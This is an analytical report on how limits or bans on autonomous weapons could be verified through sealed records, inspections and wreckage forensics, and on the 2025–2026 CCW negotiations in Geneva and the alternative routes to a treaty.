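If the weapon carries the code from the console, the two were in contact, and the timing of the command and the shot shows whether the command came first. Altmann expects the cost to be negligible, since armies already routinely record their remote attacks. In 1990 the physicist Richard Garwin proposed using similar codes to check declarations of NATO and Soviet forces in Europe, according to *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025).

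Random checks can be efficient. Suppose 1% of an army's recorded attacks broke the rule in a way that the record would reveal. Opening 300 records at random would have about a 95% chance of finding a breach (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), whether the army had made ten thousand attacks or a million. But an army that wanted to cheat would not record the forbidden attacks. The recorder on the weapon is supposed to prevent that by logging every shot, and it does for an aircraft that fires a missile and flies home.

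A one-way attack drone destroys its own box. Altmann proposes that such a weapon send its data back to the control station just before impact, but it can't do this if the enemy is jamming it. If a drone loses its link after the pilot has marked a vehicle, the console would still hold a sealed record of the marking, but nothing would show whether the drone hit that vehicle or a different one. The scheme is therefore weakest for the drones that matter most in Ukraine. Altmann says that weapons of this kind, and the possibilities for cheating in general, need more study.

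A genuine record can also mislead. If a soldier approves whatever the system proposes every four seconds, the video will still show a person approving each target. Gubrud and Altmann wanted the commander to have enough information to judge the target without relying on the machine's assessment. An investigator could tell from the recording how long the soldier looked, but not what the soldier understood.

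Armies would object that the records show what their sensors can see and how their crews work. Sealing protects each record until the army hands it over, because nobody can turn the code back into the video. (A short file, such as a set of coordinates, needs a long random number added before sealing, or an enemy could guess its contents by trying every possibility.) Delaying the handover also helps, because technical details go out of date. Altmann suggests waiting for months, though probably not much longer than a year, and an analyst quoted by Army Technology says that even the best drones in Ukraine can become obsolete within weeks. Evidence of a crime does not go out of date, however, and an army might cite secrecy when it is really worried that the video would convict its officers. Encryption cannot remove that worry.

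The scheme works better for a ban than for limits. Under a ban, a missing record of a human choice is evidence of a breach. Limits allow some attacks without a human choice, so the record has to show the types of target, the area and the time that the user set.

An army could seal those settings before launch, when the link still works. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes something similar for a hypothetical military search-and-rescue drone. Operators load a mission plan with machine-checkable rules before take-off, and the drone returns a record of how it applied them once it regains contact. The paper also proposes registering each autonomous system with the state of its software and tying the legal review to that state, so that a system could lose its registration after an unauthorised learning update. It leaves lethal weapons to a later paper, and an attack drone never regains contact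 to return a record. But the sealed settings would remain on the ground. If the weapon hit a bus outside the area set in them, either it had malfunctioned or the army had lied about the settings. Each weapon would need a serial number and a single seal, so that an army could not seal several versions and later open the convenient one.

Tamper-proof chips might help with verification by confirming which software a drone is running. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) deals mainly with data centres but considers extending the idea to military drones. It warns that a government could stop the verification at any time, so the arrangement would be stable only if both sides wanted it and each could respond in kind if the other stopped. It is still unclear how to turn a treaty commitment into a rule that a chip can check, and "military objective by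 nature" would be difficult to translate into one.

### Inspecting tests

In 2013 Gubrud and Altmann thought that militarily important autonomous weapons would need extensive testing, and that programmes on that scale would be hard to hide. Their companion piece, *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, added routine visits to sites where states develop, build and store remotely operated weapons, backed by national intelligence. They expected this to reveal anything large enough to threaten another state's security.

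That is still a reasonable expectation for, say, a swarm meant to overwhelm an aircraft carrier group, but much less so for cheap drones. A Ukrainian expert told Kramer that the Zaporizhzhia drone had learned to track its targets in virtual reality, and Ukrainian officials say Russia has been testing such drones on the city since May. Kokhanovskyy's alleged test involved ten quadcopters. Inspectors would have found no proving ground to visit in any of these cases.

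Inspection visits would most directly help enforce a ban on development, since an attack test with no operator would be a breach. Inspectors could also help check limits by watching whether a drone disables itself at the edge of its permitted area or the end of its permitted time, but that would show only that the army owns a compliant version. Measuring how often the drone mistakes a lorry for a tank would be more useful, but armies would strongly resist it, because an enemy who learned the error rate would know which disguises work.

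Governments have sometimes accepted intrusive visits. Altmann cites a defunct European treaty on conventional forces and a document, still in force, under which states exchange photographs of their weapons and observe one another's exercises. But states find it easier to accept a right of inspection than to use it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand inspections at short notice and that none has taken place.

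### Studying the wreckage

Kallenborn would look for evidence of autonomy in the drones that armies lose in huge numbers. Russia and Ukraine have each built and fielded more than a million, and each recovers some of the other's. A recovered drone may contain flight logs, images and software, and specialist organisations already trace weapons components across borders. He would also look at how drones behave in use. A response faster than human reflexes suggests that no person approved the shot, as does a swarm too large for any plausible number of pilots. Swarm size is becoming a less reliable sign as single operators learn to run several drones, and drones on pre-programmed routes can look like a coordinated swarm.

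This method worked well in the Zaporizhzhia investigation because several drones failed to explode and the important software was readable. Those conditions will not last. Drones can encrypt or destroy their memory, and Russian engineers have known since August 2026 that Ukrainian investigators read the memory of Russian drones. Small Wars Journal adds that attacks without a data link leave no operator's log or video feed, which makes violations easier to deny.

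Wreckage can help investigators check compliance with either a ban or limits. They can look for antennas to help judge whether a person was involved, and examine the list of objects in the software to help judge whether the army kept to permitted targets. If that list includes propane tanks, the drone breaks a rule that confines autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, and investigators can establish this without resolving whether a human was in control. Rules about targeting people are harder to check, because software that recognises people could make a drone hold fire when they are near or guide it towards them. Investigators would have to find the instruction that determines what the drone does after a match.

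The owner of a downed drone cannot refuse the examination on grounds of secrecy. The side that recovers the drone has its own reason for secrecy, because publishing the findings would show the enemy what to hide next time. It also has a stake in the result, so third countries would find the evidence more convincing if it came from an independent laboratory with agreed rules for handling it. Setting up such a laboratory would not require the consent of the army that launched the drone.

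### Rules that nobody verifies

Limits look harder to verify than a ban. An investigator can show that an army broke a complete ban by proving that a machine selected the target, but showing that it broke a limit usually also requires establishing the target category, the boundary or the time. A narrower ban on autonomous weapons that target people loses some of this advantage, because the investigator must also show that the weapon's target profile represented people. The difference matters less than it seems, because every option except existing law requires proof that a machine selected the target, which is the hard part.

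Limits on target types have one practical advantage, because anyone can see a strike on something like a petrol station. A treaty could use this to shift the burden of proof. An army accused of striking a forbidden type of target would have to produce a sealed record of a human decision, or states would treat the strike as autonomous.

Defenders of limits can also reply that the laws of war mostly work without inspectors. Gubrud and Altmann themselves list the bans on expanding bullets, X-ray-invisible fragments and blinding lasers as rules that have no compliance measures but that states regularly respect. However, armies could get most of what those weapons offered in other ways. The Biological Weapons Convention also lacks formal verification, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls its violations notorious. Limits without inspectors seem to work when few governments are tempted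 to break them.

Armies keep to the laws of war partly through their own discipline. Software makes this easier to enforce, because a ministry can fix the search area and target list for thousands of drones and require authorisation to change them, whereas an officer cannot watch every soldier with a rifle. The ministry can also read its own logs and code, which outsiders cannot. Gubrud and Altmann would also make it a crime under national law to build or use forbidden weapons, and would require soldiers to refuse and report violations. But central control also means that one order could remove a limit from the whole fleet overnight.

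Exposure works slowly and unevenly. Newspapers reported the Zaporizhzhia strike seven weeks later, while the alleged test near Chasiv Yar took about two years to become public, and did so only because a developer talked. Publicity probably matters more to Ukraine, which needs foreign governments to keep supplying it, than to Russia, which has gone on bombing cities openly. Campaigners have made exposure work for the mine and cluster munition treaties, whose volunteer monitors Gubrud and Altmann describe as the treaties' independent verification system in practice.

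*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) notes that no outside power can force a state to obey an arms control agreement, so states generally rely on reciprocity, the threat of responding in kind. In one respect, autonomous weapons suit this approach well. Russian commanders know that if they let drones hunt infantry without a pilot, Ukraine could load similar software within weeks, which would leave both armies' soldiers worse off. Each side also collects the other's wreckage, so neither depends on an inspector to find out whether the other has deployed such software.

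The threat of retaliation is weaker when the victims are civilians, because the laws of war forbid an army to attack civilians in return for attacks on its own. Ukraine could not lawfully answer the petrol station strike in kind. The threat is also weaker between unequal sides, since an army short of infantry may gain so much from unpiloted drones that it would accept their use against its own side. The interwar submarine rules broke down under similar pressures.

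How much verification states need depends on what a cheat could gain. Altmann worries that a government that secretly keeps a forbidden weapon could use it to inflict a fatal defeat on one that kept its word. A swarm built to destroy an enemy's radars and aircraft in one morning could do this, because the victim might have nothing left to retaliate with. A drone that hunts lorries or riflemen could hardly do so, because the enemy would copy it within weeks. Gubrud and Altmann made a similar distinction, judging that records, inspections and forensic investigation would be enough to verify a ban on weapons that attack people and non-strategic military targets, but that weapons of strategic concern might need stronger measures.

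Altmann suggests that governments could start keeping sealed records voluntarily, before any treaty, with a trusted intermediary holding the codes. An army that expects false accusations over its piloted drones would have a reason to do so, since it could then prove that a person had chosen the target. Refusing would not be an admission, but it would make an army's denials less credible the next time a drone without an antenna came down in a city.

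## The Geneva talks: what was agreed and what was blocked

A government can keep sealed records on its own, but rules about what autonomous weapons may attack require agreement from other governments. Governments have argued about such rules since 2014, mostly in Geneva. In September 2026 the Group of Governmental Experts adopted a text by consensus, but in November the parties to the CCW could not agree to negotiate a treaty based on it.

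### From the first meetings to the final week

The talks began with informal meetings in 2014, and in 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles that mostly repeated existing law. Supporters of a treaty hoped the Sixth Review Conference would open negotiations, but it only prolonged the discussions. It met from 13 to 17 December 2021, according to the GGE on LAWS's *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022).

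The group's task became more concrete in 2023, when the parties asked for elements of an instrument. In a briefing to other diplomats (Netherlands and You, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*), in den Bosch said that the group had never before had a three-year mandate. He described his rolling text as his "best guess" at what the elements might be. He was also under pressure to finish early, because the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2025, which was more than the parties had asked him for.

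By September 2025, 42 countries, with Brazil speaking for them, considered the draft good enough to start negotiations. A year later, more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW parties among them, just over half of the treaty's 128.

The text they were endorsing kept changing. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a first version from November 2024 and updates in March, May and September 2025. In den Bosch issued further versions in December 2025 and on 5 June 2026. In July he copied the June text into a draft of the group's final report, and in August he sent round more suggestions. When the last session opened on 31 August, he told delegations they had the meeting room for only thirty more hours.

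### How the main provisions changed

The table follows seven provisions from the December draft to the text that the group adopted on 4 September 2026.

| Provision | December 2025 draft | July 2026 draft report | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only against military objectives | States "should" restrict use to "military objects" | Absent | Absent |
| No making or transferring of systems that cannot be used lawfully | States "shall refrain" | Present | Absent |
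| Limits on target types, area, duration and number of attacks | States "should" limit them | Present | Seem to remain, in general terms |
| No use where the effects cannot be foreseen and limited | Prohibited | Prohibited | Absent |
| No significant change of mission without a human | States "should" ensure this | Present | Absent |
| Predictable, reliable and traceable systems | Not mentioned | Required | Absent |
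| Ban on systems aimed at people | Absent | Absent | Absent |

The restriction to military objectives was removed first. The ICRC traces it to the May 2025 draft. The December draft still had it, loosely worded as "military objects", in the same sentence as the defined perimeter. It was missing from the July draft report, which kept the substance of the June text, so it must have been removed between the March session and 5 June. The most likely reason is that it would have been a new rule, forbidding attacks that existing law allows. The ICRC proposed restoring it in stricter form, as "military objectives by nature". That proposal was not among the latest changes that in den Bosch went through paragraph by paragraph on 3 September.

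The duty not to make or transfer unlawful systems stayed in the draft until that same day. In the December version, states "shall refrain" from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that no army could use lawfully. They could keep a minimum number for training and developing countermeasures, though Acheson recorded that some participants objected to this exception in January 2026. The clause mattered because it was the draft's only direct rule on owning such weapons. Existing law already forbids using them, but a government could still build them and sell them to someone willing to use them.

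According to the United Nations transcript for 3 September, In den Bosch explained the deletion when he presented the revised text. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty. Changing it to "should" risked weakening obligations that states already had, so he took the paragraph out and suggested that future negotiations might return to it. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the decision, and Armenia said it would have liked the text to cover the risk of weapons being diverted after a transfer.

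The objection to "shall" makes sense even though the document could not bind anyone whichever verb it used. France and Portugal reminded the room that they were not writing a treaty. But the parties were also deciding what text later negotiators would start from, and a government that opposes a binding rule in 2028 will find it easier to resist if that text does not already contain the sentence.

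Limits on target types, area, duration and number of attacks did better. On 3 September, in den Bosch said one of the control measures was essentially wording from the group's 2023 report, with additions to make it usable. He probably meant these limits, because the 2023 report had already asked states to limit the types of targets and the duration, area and scale of an operation when necessary. A week later, several delegations listed what the final text had lost, and none mentioned the limits on area, duration or number of attacks.

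The text no longer seems to set demanding limits, though. At the preparatory meeting for the Review Conference, Norway complained that it lists only some of the measures relevant to human control. The ICRC said the text repeats general rules instead of giving developers and users the specific guidance they need. Maat for Peace, an Egyptian NGO, was still asking for precise limits on time, area and type of target. A general principle would not stop a commander from ordering a drone to search a whole province.

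The rule against a weapon changing its own mission was also dropped. It was apparently still in the text on the last evening, when Turkey stated for the record its interpretation of a paragraph on mission parameters. The group reconvened for a closing session at 7:30 p.m. and adopted the report that night. Norway and France later listed human authorisation of mission changes among the report's omissions.

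### What fell in the last two days

The December and July drafts both prohibited the use of an autonomous weapon whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. In August the ICRC called this paragraph essential. The adopted text omits it, which Brazil considered a failure to acknowledge an existing legal duty.

The group could agree on little except existing law, yet it dropped a piece of it, possibly because its members are not all bound by the same rules. The dropped paragraph closely resembled a sentence in Additional Protocol I that forbids methods of attack whose effects cannot be limited as the protocol requires. The United States, Turkey, India and Israel have not joined the protocol. Many lawyers think the rule binds them anyway as custom, but a government may still reject a particular wording of it. The American delegate told the group on 3 September that members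 belong to different treaties and that anything presented as a legal principle had to be stated accurately. Because the group decides by consensus, its list of existing duties can include only those that every member accepts in the same words.

Brazil said that all previous versions had required systems to be predictable, reliable and traceable, but those words are not in the December draft, though they were in the June text. In den Bosch acknowledged on 3 September that some delegations did not see them as agreed legal terms, and he added explanations to try to keep them. The words had been removed by the next night, which Brazil, Norway and Mexico regretted. Ireland also regretted losing the reference to ethical perspectives and the duty to review a weapon again after modifying it.

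These late deletions show that consensus gives more bargaining power to governments satisfied with existing law. When in den Bosch presented the revised draft, Switzerland warned that further deletions could put the whole package in jeopardy, Brazil called further dilution untenable, and Belgium said the only way to build from there was up. The group then removed more, and all three joined the consensus. Governments that want new rules have little to show for three years of work if the talks collapse, while governments satisfied with existing law can easily accept a collapse and can therefore have a paragraph removed by insisting on it.

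The ICRC proposed a paragraph forbidding states to develop or use autonomous weapons that target people. On the opening day, according to the United Nations transcript, Sri Lanka asked for an explicit and unconditional ban. The Holy See went further, proposing to prohibit any autonomous weapon whose use could be expected to kill civilians incidentally, which would rule out many attacks that the law permits with other weapons. None of these proposals entered the text.

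The group agreed on a definition, on the need for control and human judgement, on some measures to provide them, on reducing bias in the systems, and on the principle that states cannot transfer responsibility to machines. It asked the Review Conference to endorse these elements "without prejudice" to later discussions. On the last evening, Turkey said it could not join the consensus without that qualification.

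### What governments wanted next

At the preparatory meeting the week after the text was adopted, almost every government praised it, which was easy because it created no obligations. They disagreed about whether the next step should be a negotiation.

Russia hoped the conference would endorse the report and wanted the group to remain a forum for discussions, but it still saw no case for additional restrictions. The United States welcomed the definition and the paragraphs on human judgement, then asked for more time on how existing rules apply and on when a modified weapon needs a new review. It suggested a mandate of several years with more sessions each year, separate subgroups for legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about national practice. That could be a serious plan for detailed work, because the unresolved questions are difficult, but it would also postpone the question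 of a treaty for years.

India likewise wanted enough time to deliberate, and proposed that states use the group to share how they apply the elements at home. It also said the group should avoid stigmatising emerging technologies or hindering research. China supported continuing to develop rules within the convention and wanted a next mandate that everyone could accept, but did not say whether the rules should be legally binding.

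Turkey gave the clearest rejection of a treaty, on the last evening of the September session. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate recalled Turkey's view that the group's work should be neither a step towards a binding instrument nor the basis for one. The delegate also said that nothing in the report should require governments to share source code or training data.

Austria found the outcome well below its expectations but still wanted to negotiate a protocol. It argued that another round of discussion would not settle anything the last week had left open. Brazil called a simple extension of the talks unacceptable. France thought the report had confirmed the two-tier approach and could support a mandate to negotiate, but it was ready to work on any mandate that might win consensus. The French and American lists of unresolved issues both included the review of modified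 weapons.

Singapore made the best argument against hurrying. Its delegate said that many governments regard a binding treaty as the gold standard, but that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states with the most capable weapons refused to join. The argument has merit, though the Ottawa Convention has changed what many armies do even though the largest military powers have not joined it.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

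In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama jointly proposed that an expert group open to all parties negotiate a protocol over twenty-five days in 2027 and deliver a draft the same year (Løvold, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, 2026). The proposal named no prohibitions or restrictions, and the negotiators were to build on the September elements. This was a sensible tactic because opponents had no specific rule to attack and had to oppose negotiation itself, which they were prepared to do.

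Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the committee on autonomous weapons, proposed a slower plan on 23 October. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that it provided for fifteen days of talks in 2027 and fifteen in 2028, ending with a "draft protocol". The group had just spent thirty days producing a non-binding list of elements, so another thirty was little time for a whole treaty. Six days after Schialer's proposal, 163 countries voted for a General Assembly resolution on the subject, but that vote does not bind the Geneva talks, which work by consensus.

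Russia blocked the adoption of the agenda when the conference opened on 16 November, in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). A similar issue had come up in August, when Russia accepted the group's rules of procedure on the understanding that non-governmental participants would not politicise the meeting or accuse states of anything. Its delegate said the decision on the rules would lapse if they did. Russia also insisted that the arrangement set no precedent for other meetings under the convention, which left the question of observers' rights open for November.

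Because the conference decides by consensus, a dispute over who may speak can delay decisions about weapons. The conference cannot discuss a mandate until it has an agenda, so a government that wants to avoid a decision on the mandate can use up time on the agenda. Russia may have intended this, or it may simply have objected to having critics in the room. Either way, the dispute took up part of a five-day meeting.

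Midway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the 98 more loosely than that headline does, as states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. They may also include countries outside the CCW, as the campaign's August count did. The total is still far higher than the 42 states that had been ready to negotiate on the draft a year earlier, though the two lists do not measure quite the same thing.

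The conference ran a day over and ended on Saturday 21 November. Jurist reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covers the weapons. The parties gave the Group of Governmental Experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument. Once the drafting is finished, the parties will decide whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. They kept Schialer's two-year timetable but dropped the commitment to negotiate a protocol.

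The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Both reactions are fair. In 2023 the parties asked for elements of an instrument, and they have now asked for the instrument itself. But the decision on its legal form will also need consensus, so any government that opposed a treaty in November 2026 will be able to block one in 2028.

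Leaving the form open also affects how delegations will bargain. A government that dislikes binding rules has a reason to keep each sentence weak in case the text becomes a protocol. It might accept more detail in a document that was certain to be voluntary. But the United States and Russia would not have helped draft a protocol on the terms the seven states proposed, and rules written without them would not affect their armies.

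### Which obstacles stand in the way of a ban, and which in the way of limits

The need for consensus hinders both limits and bans. A limit can stay in the text even after drafters remove its figures or replace "must" with "should". A ban on a type of weapon is harder to water down, because drafters can only narrow the range of weapons it covers, until it forbids nothing that any army wants. The prohibitions in the December draft had reached that point, since they applied only to systems or uses that were already illegal.

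Disputed definitions are a bigger problem for a ban than for a treaty of limits. Under a ban, the wording of the definition decides which weapons an army must scrap. Under a treaty of limits, a weapon that falls inside the definition by mistake stays in service under conditions, many of which its users may already meet. Such a treaty would change little for the Phalanx, a ship-defence gun.

Disputes over the definition in the group's last week suggest that the argument over a ban could take a long time. According to the United Nations transcript for 1 September, delegations debated whether to add "with lethal force" to the definition. Israel, Japan and Greece were in favour. Belgium feared that the words would exclude weapons not designed to kill, and Switzerland proposed "with force" as a compromise. Delegations also disagreed about weapons for which a person picks the target but not the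 time of the attack. Brazil and others wanted the exclusion for such weapons to depend on the circumstances as well as the target, so that a drone could not roam for hours and still escape the rules. China replied that a condition about timing would bring many non-autonomous weapons into the definition, because armies have used weapons with passive triggers since the First World War and nobody can fix in advance when one will go off.

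Norway read the phrase "specific group of targets" strictly. A convoy on a particular road would qualify, but three enemy fighters in different parts of the battlefield would not, even if an officer had named each of them. Delegations were working on a definition that had no consequences for any weapon. The definition would be much harder to settle if a ban depended on it.

The claim that existing law is enough is a direct argument against a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons, because existing law contains no such ban. It weakens limits less directly. A government can accept a limit and explain that it merely describes what the law already requires, as Turkey did with every "must" in the text. The limit stays in the text, but the government has not agreed to do anything differently. The American approach has a similar effect. The US delegate wanted the text to separate legal duties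 clearly from everything else, which is a reasonable demand for accuracy, but it also means that any limit going beyond current law enters the document as advice.

Resistance to legally binding rules applies equally to bans and limits, and it shapes the wording before anyone discusses a treaty. Negotiators deleted the clause on making and transferring weapons for this reason, though hardly anyone had openly attacked its content. However, a voluntary text weakens a ban more than a limit. An army can still use a voluntary limit to guide its instructions to officers, who follow instructions with or without a treaty. But a voluntary promise not to build a weapon gives a rival little reason to stop building its own, unless the rival can check that the promise is kept.

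### Whether limits did better than a ban

None of the 2025 and 2026 drafts included a complete ban, so states at the talks did not choose directly between a ban and limits. The ICRC wants two narrower bans. States rejected the one on weapons that target people, and the one on unpredictable systems was dropped in the final days despite what the ICRC called broad support.

Limits that would have changed what armies may do also fared poorly. The restriction to military objectives, a limit on use, was dropped months before the clause on making and transferring weapons, which was closer to a ban. Limits on area and duration probably survived because each state can decide for itself what area and duration they allow. Provisions survived when every party already accepted them as its own duty or when their wording left the hard decision to each government, and this mattered more than whether they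 were bans or limits.

Limits do have a better starting position for 2027. States disagree partly over who should set them. Russia itself has named limits on targets, duration, area and scale as means of control, but insists that each state choose its own. That leaves room to bargain. For example, each government could publish the maximum area and duration it allows for a given type of weapon, which would build on the American and Indian proposals to exchange national practice. A published figure could be far too generous, but other states could see it and ask about it. The disagreement over anti-personnel autonomous weapons is about whether to ban them at all, so a compromise is harder to find.

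Norway and Switzerland suggested that the new instrument might combine binding and non-binding parts. Norway also pointed to the negotiations that in 2003 produced the convention's fifth protocol, on explosives left behind after wars. The parties supplemented those talks with meetings of experts. A combined instrument could suit the two-tier approach well, with binding bans on a few weapons and detailed guidance on the rest. Given what happened in September, though, voluntary guidance without the bans would be easier to agree on. Campaigners fear that outcome most, because the guidance would describe how to use drones that hunt people without saying that nobody should use them.

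Supporters of a treaty have some leverage because they could move the talks to a forum that decides by vote. Russia and India can each block a decision in the CCW but not in such a forum, so they have a reason to keep the CCW talks productive enough that other governments do not leave. Russia told the preparatory meeting that discussing autonomous weapons in any other forum would be counterproductive, and India warned against parallel sets of rules.

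## Routes outside the consensus talks

Russia and India can block a rule on autonomous weapons only while governments keep the subject within the CCW. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that In den Bosch, who was still chairing the group, warned in March 2026 that some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty if the talks failed. The November conference postponed the question of a binding treaty until 2028, and Løvold concluded that states serious about protecting people from these weapons would have to go elsewhere.

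States could go to the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote, or use a clause in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) that lets a majority of its parties call a conference. A smaller group could write its own treaty. Governments can also make joint promises without a treaty, and a single government or company can restrict itself. No route binds a state that refuses to join, so the value of each depends heavily on which states would stay out.

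### The General Assembly

Every autumn since 2023, the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, has voted on a resolution about autonomous weapons.

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | States against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Russia, the United States and three others |
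| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United States |

The full Assembly votes again in December, with similar results: 152 to 4 in 2023, 166 to 3 in 2024 and 164 to 6 in 2025. The United States supported the first two resolutions and opposed the third.

These majorities are less impressive given what governments were voting for. The 2024 resolution led to two days of informal consultations in New York the following May, which 96 states attended. According to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), Austria and thirty co-sponsors then settled for a text that only encouraged "further exchanges" and asked the CCW's parties to finish their elements. The resolution voted on 29 October 2026 went further and called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", as Løvold reported. But it left the decision to a body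 in which Russia and the United States, which had just voted no, could block negotiations. A government could support all four resolutions without wanting the Assembly to do anything itself.

The General Assembly could also start treaty negotiations itself. It convened the conference that produced the CCW, according to the United Nations report on that conference, and in 2016 it voted to start negotiations on a treaty banning nuclear weapons. Any member may propose that it do the same for autonomous weapons. If the Assembly required a two-thirds majority, Austria could lose 51 of the 163 supporters to the other side and still win, by 112 votes to 56. But a treaty negotiated this way may not bind the states that have the weapons. The nuclear ban was adopted by 122 states in July 2017, and none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined.

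The five states that voted no in October would probably stay out of a similar treaty on autonomous weapons. China and India might too, since India voted against even the mild 2023 resolution and China abstained.

The Assembly suits a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons better than it suits detailed limits, partly because an Assembly treaty could cover both police and armies. The CCW's first article, printed in the ICRC's *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (2005), excludes riots and other violence short of armed conflict. A new CCW protocol could widen that scope, but if it did not, police forces could still use the weapons on crowds. Detailed limits, such as rules on search areas and flight times, need advice from armies that use the weapons, and several of those armies would be absent from the Assembly talks.

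### Calling a conference under Article 8

Article 8 of the CCW offers a way around the consensus rule, at least at the beginning. UNODA notes that any party may propose a new protocol at any time. The UN Secretary-General must then ask all the parties for their views and, if a majority (65 of the 128) agrees, promptly convene a conference to which every state is invited.

That number is within reach. By 4 September, Automated Decision Research had counted 70 parties in favour of negotiating on the basis of the Geneva text. But many of them had spoken of negotiations "within the CCW", and they had endorsed versions written before the last deletions. Replying to the Secretary-General would also be more pointed than joining a statement, since everyone would know it was meant to get past Russia and the United States. If six of the 70 changed their minds and no other party replaced them, the proposal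 would fail.

In August, Stop Killer Robots recommended using Article 8 if the Review Conference could not agree on a mandate to negotiate. The campaign's briefing explained how to call an Article 8 conference but not how that conference would adopt a text, which is the difficult part.

Article 8 provides only that new protocols "shall be adopted in the same manner as this Convention". States adopted the convention in 1980 without a vote. According to Rosert (2021), in *Majorities, Not Consensus*, this was because the delegates could not agree on how to vote. She cites a 1995 opinion from the UN's legal office that their failure to decide set no rule for later conferences, which are free to choose another procedure. She proposes that delegates keep aiming for consensus but decide by a two-thirds vote if they fail.

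The general law of treaties supports her. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a conference adopts a text by two thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses a different rule. Russia would reply that Article 8 contains its own rule and that more than forty years of practice show what it means. The conference would therefore probably open with a dispute over voting rules, and if the supporters lost it, they would face the same veto as in the consensus talks.

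Supporters might also lack the votes. Rosert suggests a threshold of two thirds of the CCW's parties, which is 86 states, 16 more than the 70 counted in September. A threshold based on states present and voting would be easier to meet, particularly if opponents boycotted the conference. Opponents could make it harder by attending, but their presence would lend the vote some legitimacy.

A protocol adopted by vote would enter into force six months after the twentieth state accepted it, but only for the states that had accepted it, so Russia could be outvoted and still not be bound by it.

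Article 7 of the convention matters more for the choice between a ban and limits. If one side in a war has not accepted a protocol, the states that have accepted it "remain bound" towards one another. This implies that they are not bound towards the outsider unless it agrees to apply the protocol too. If Poland accepted a protocol limiting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, and Russia did not, Poland could use autonomous drones against ordinary supply lorries in a war between the two, subject to the general laws of war.

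A clause that applies the protocol only to wars between its members makes limits easier to accept, because a government near Russia would not be bound when fighting an enemy that had not joined. But the protocol might not apply in the war where people most needed it. The clause also fits badly with a ban on development, since an army that may use a weapon against non-members will want to build it beforehand. Drafters could write a ban that applies in all circumstances, but they would lose the governments the clause was meant to reassure.

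One advantage of the CCW over a purely interstate agreement is that its rules bind every side in a civil war on a member's territory, including armed groups. A militia with cheap drones might still ignore them.

### A treaty among willing states

Any government can invite others to negotiate. Canada did so for anti-personnel mines in 1996 and Norway for cluster munitions in 2007, and in both cases states began signing a treaty less than two years later. Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) recommended the same approach for autonomous weapons, with a shared aim, decisions by vote, a firm deadline and open participation. Human Rights Watch had seen Russia use up two of the five days of a March 2022 meeting on procedure, after sanctions kept Russian delegates from travelling to Geneva.

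The seven states that proposed in October to negotiate a protocol, including Austria and Brazil, are the obvious organisers. Belgium, also one of the seven, warned that month that failure to adopt a treaty mandate would weaken confidence in the CCW. Public opinion might help these governments at home. Løvold cites a survey in which 94% of British respondents supported a treaty controlling AI weapons, though the survey came from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a treaty.

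The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel would almost certainly stay out of a treaty negotiated outside the consensus talks. Turkey presumably would too, since it rejected even a step towards a binding instrument, and Ukraine could hardly join if Russia did not. The treaty would then leave out both armies in the war where autonomous attacks are most likely, along with many of the countries that make the weapons.

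Even so, the treaty could be worth having. Members could not make the forbidden weapons for sale to others or buy them, which would shrink the market for exporters. Companies in member states would have a legal reason to refuse a contract. Members could also insist that allies not launch such weapons from members' territory, if the drafters included that rule. After a strike like the one in Zaporizhzhia, governments could cite a written rule, even if it didn't bind Russia.

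How much of this happens depends on whether countries with large arms industries join. France has supported a mandate to negotiate, but within the CCW, and Britain told the September preparatory meeting that the CCW was "uniquely suited" to the work, according to the United Nations transcript. A treaty would mostly bind countries that were not going to build the weapons unless France, Germany and Britain joined, in which case it would affect European drone manufacturers and NATO planning.

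A separate treaty suits a narrow ban much better than limits. A government that has no drones capable of hunting people gives up little by promising never to acquire any, and the mine treaty shows that many states will accept such a rule without the largest powers. Limits would require members that own autonomous weapons to restrict attacks on vehicles and bridges while their most likely enemies accepted no limits. Human Rights Watch wants a two-tier treaty that combines a ban with limits. Negotiators could make the limits easier to accept by copying the CCW's clause on enemies not bound by the treaty, but campaigners would probably regard that as a major loophole.

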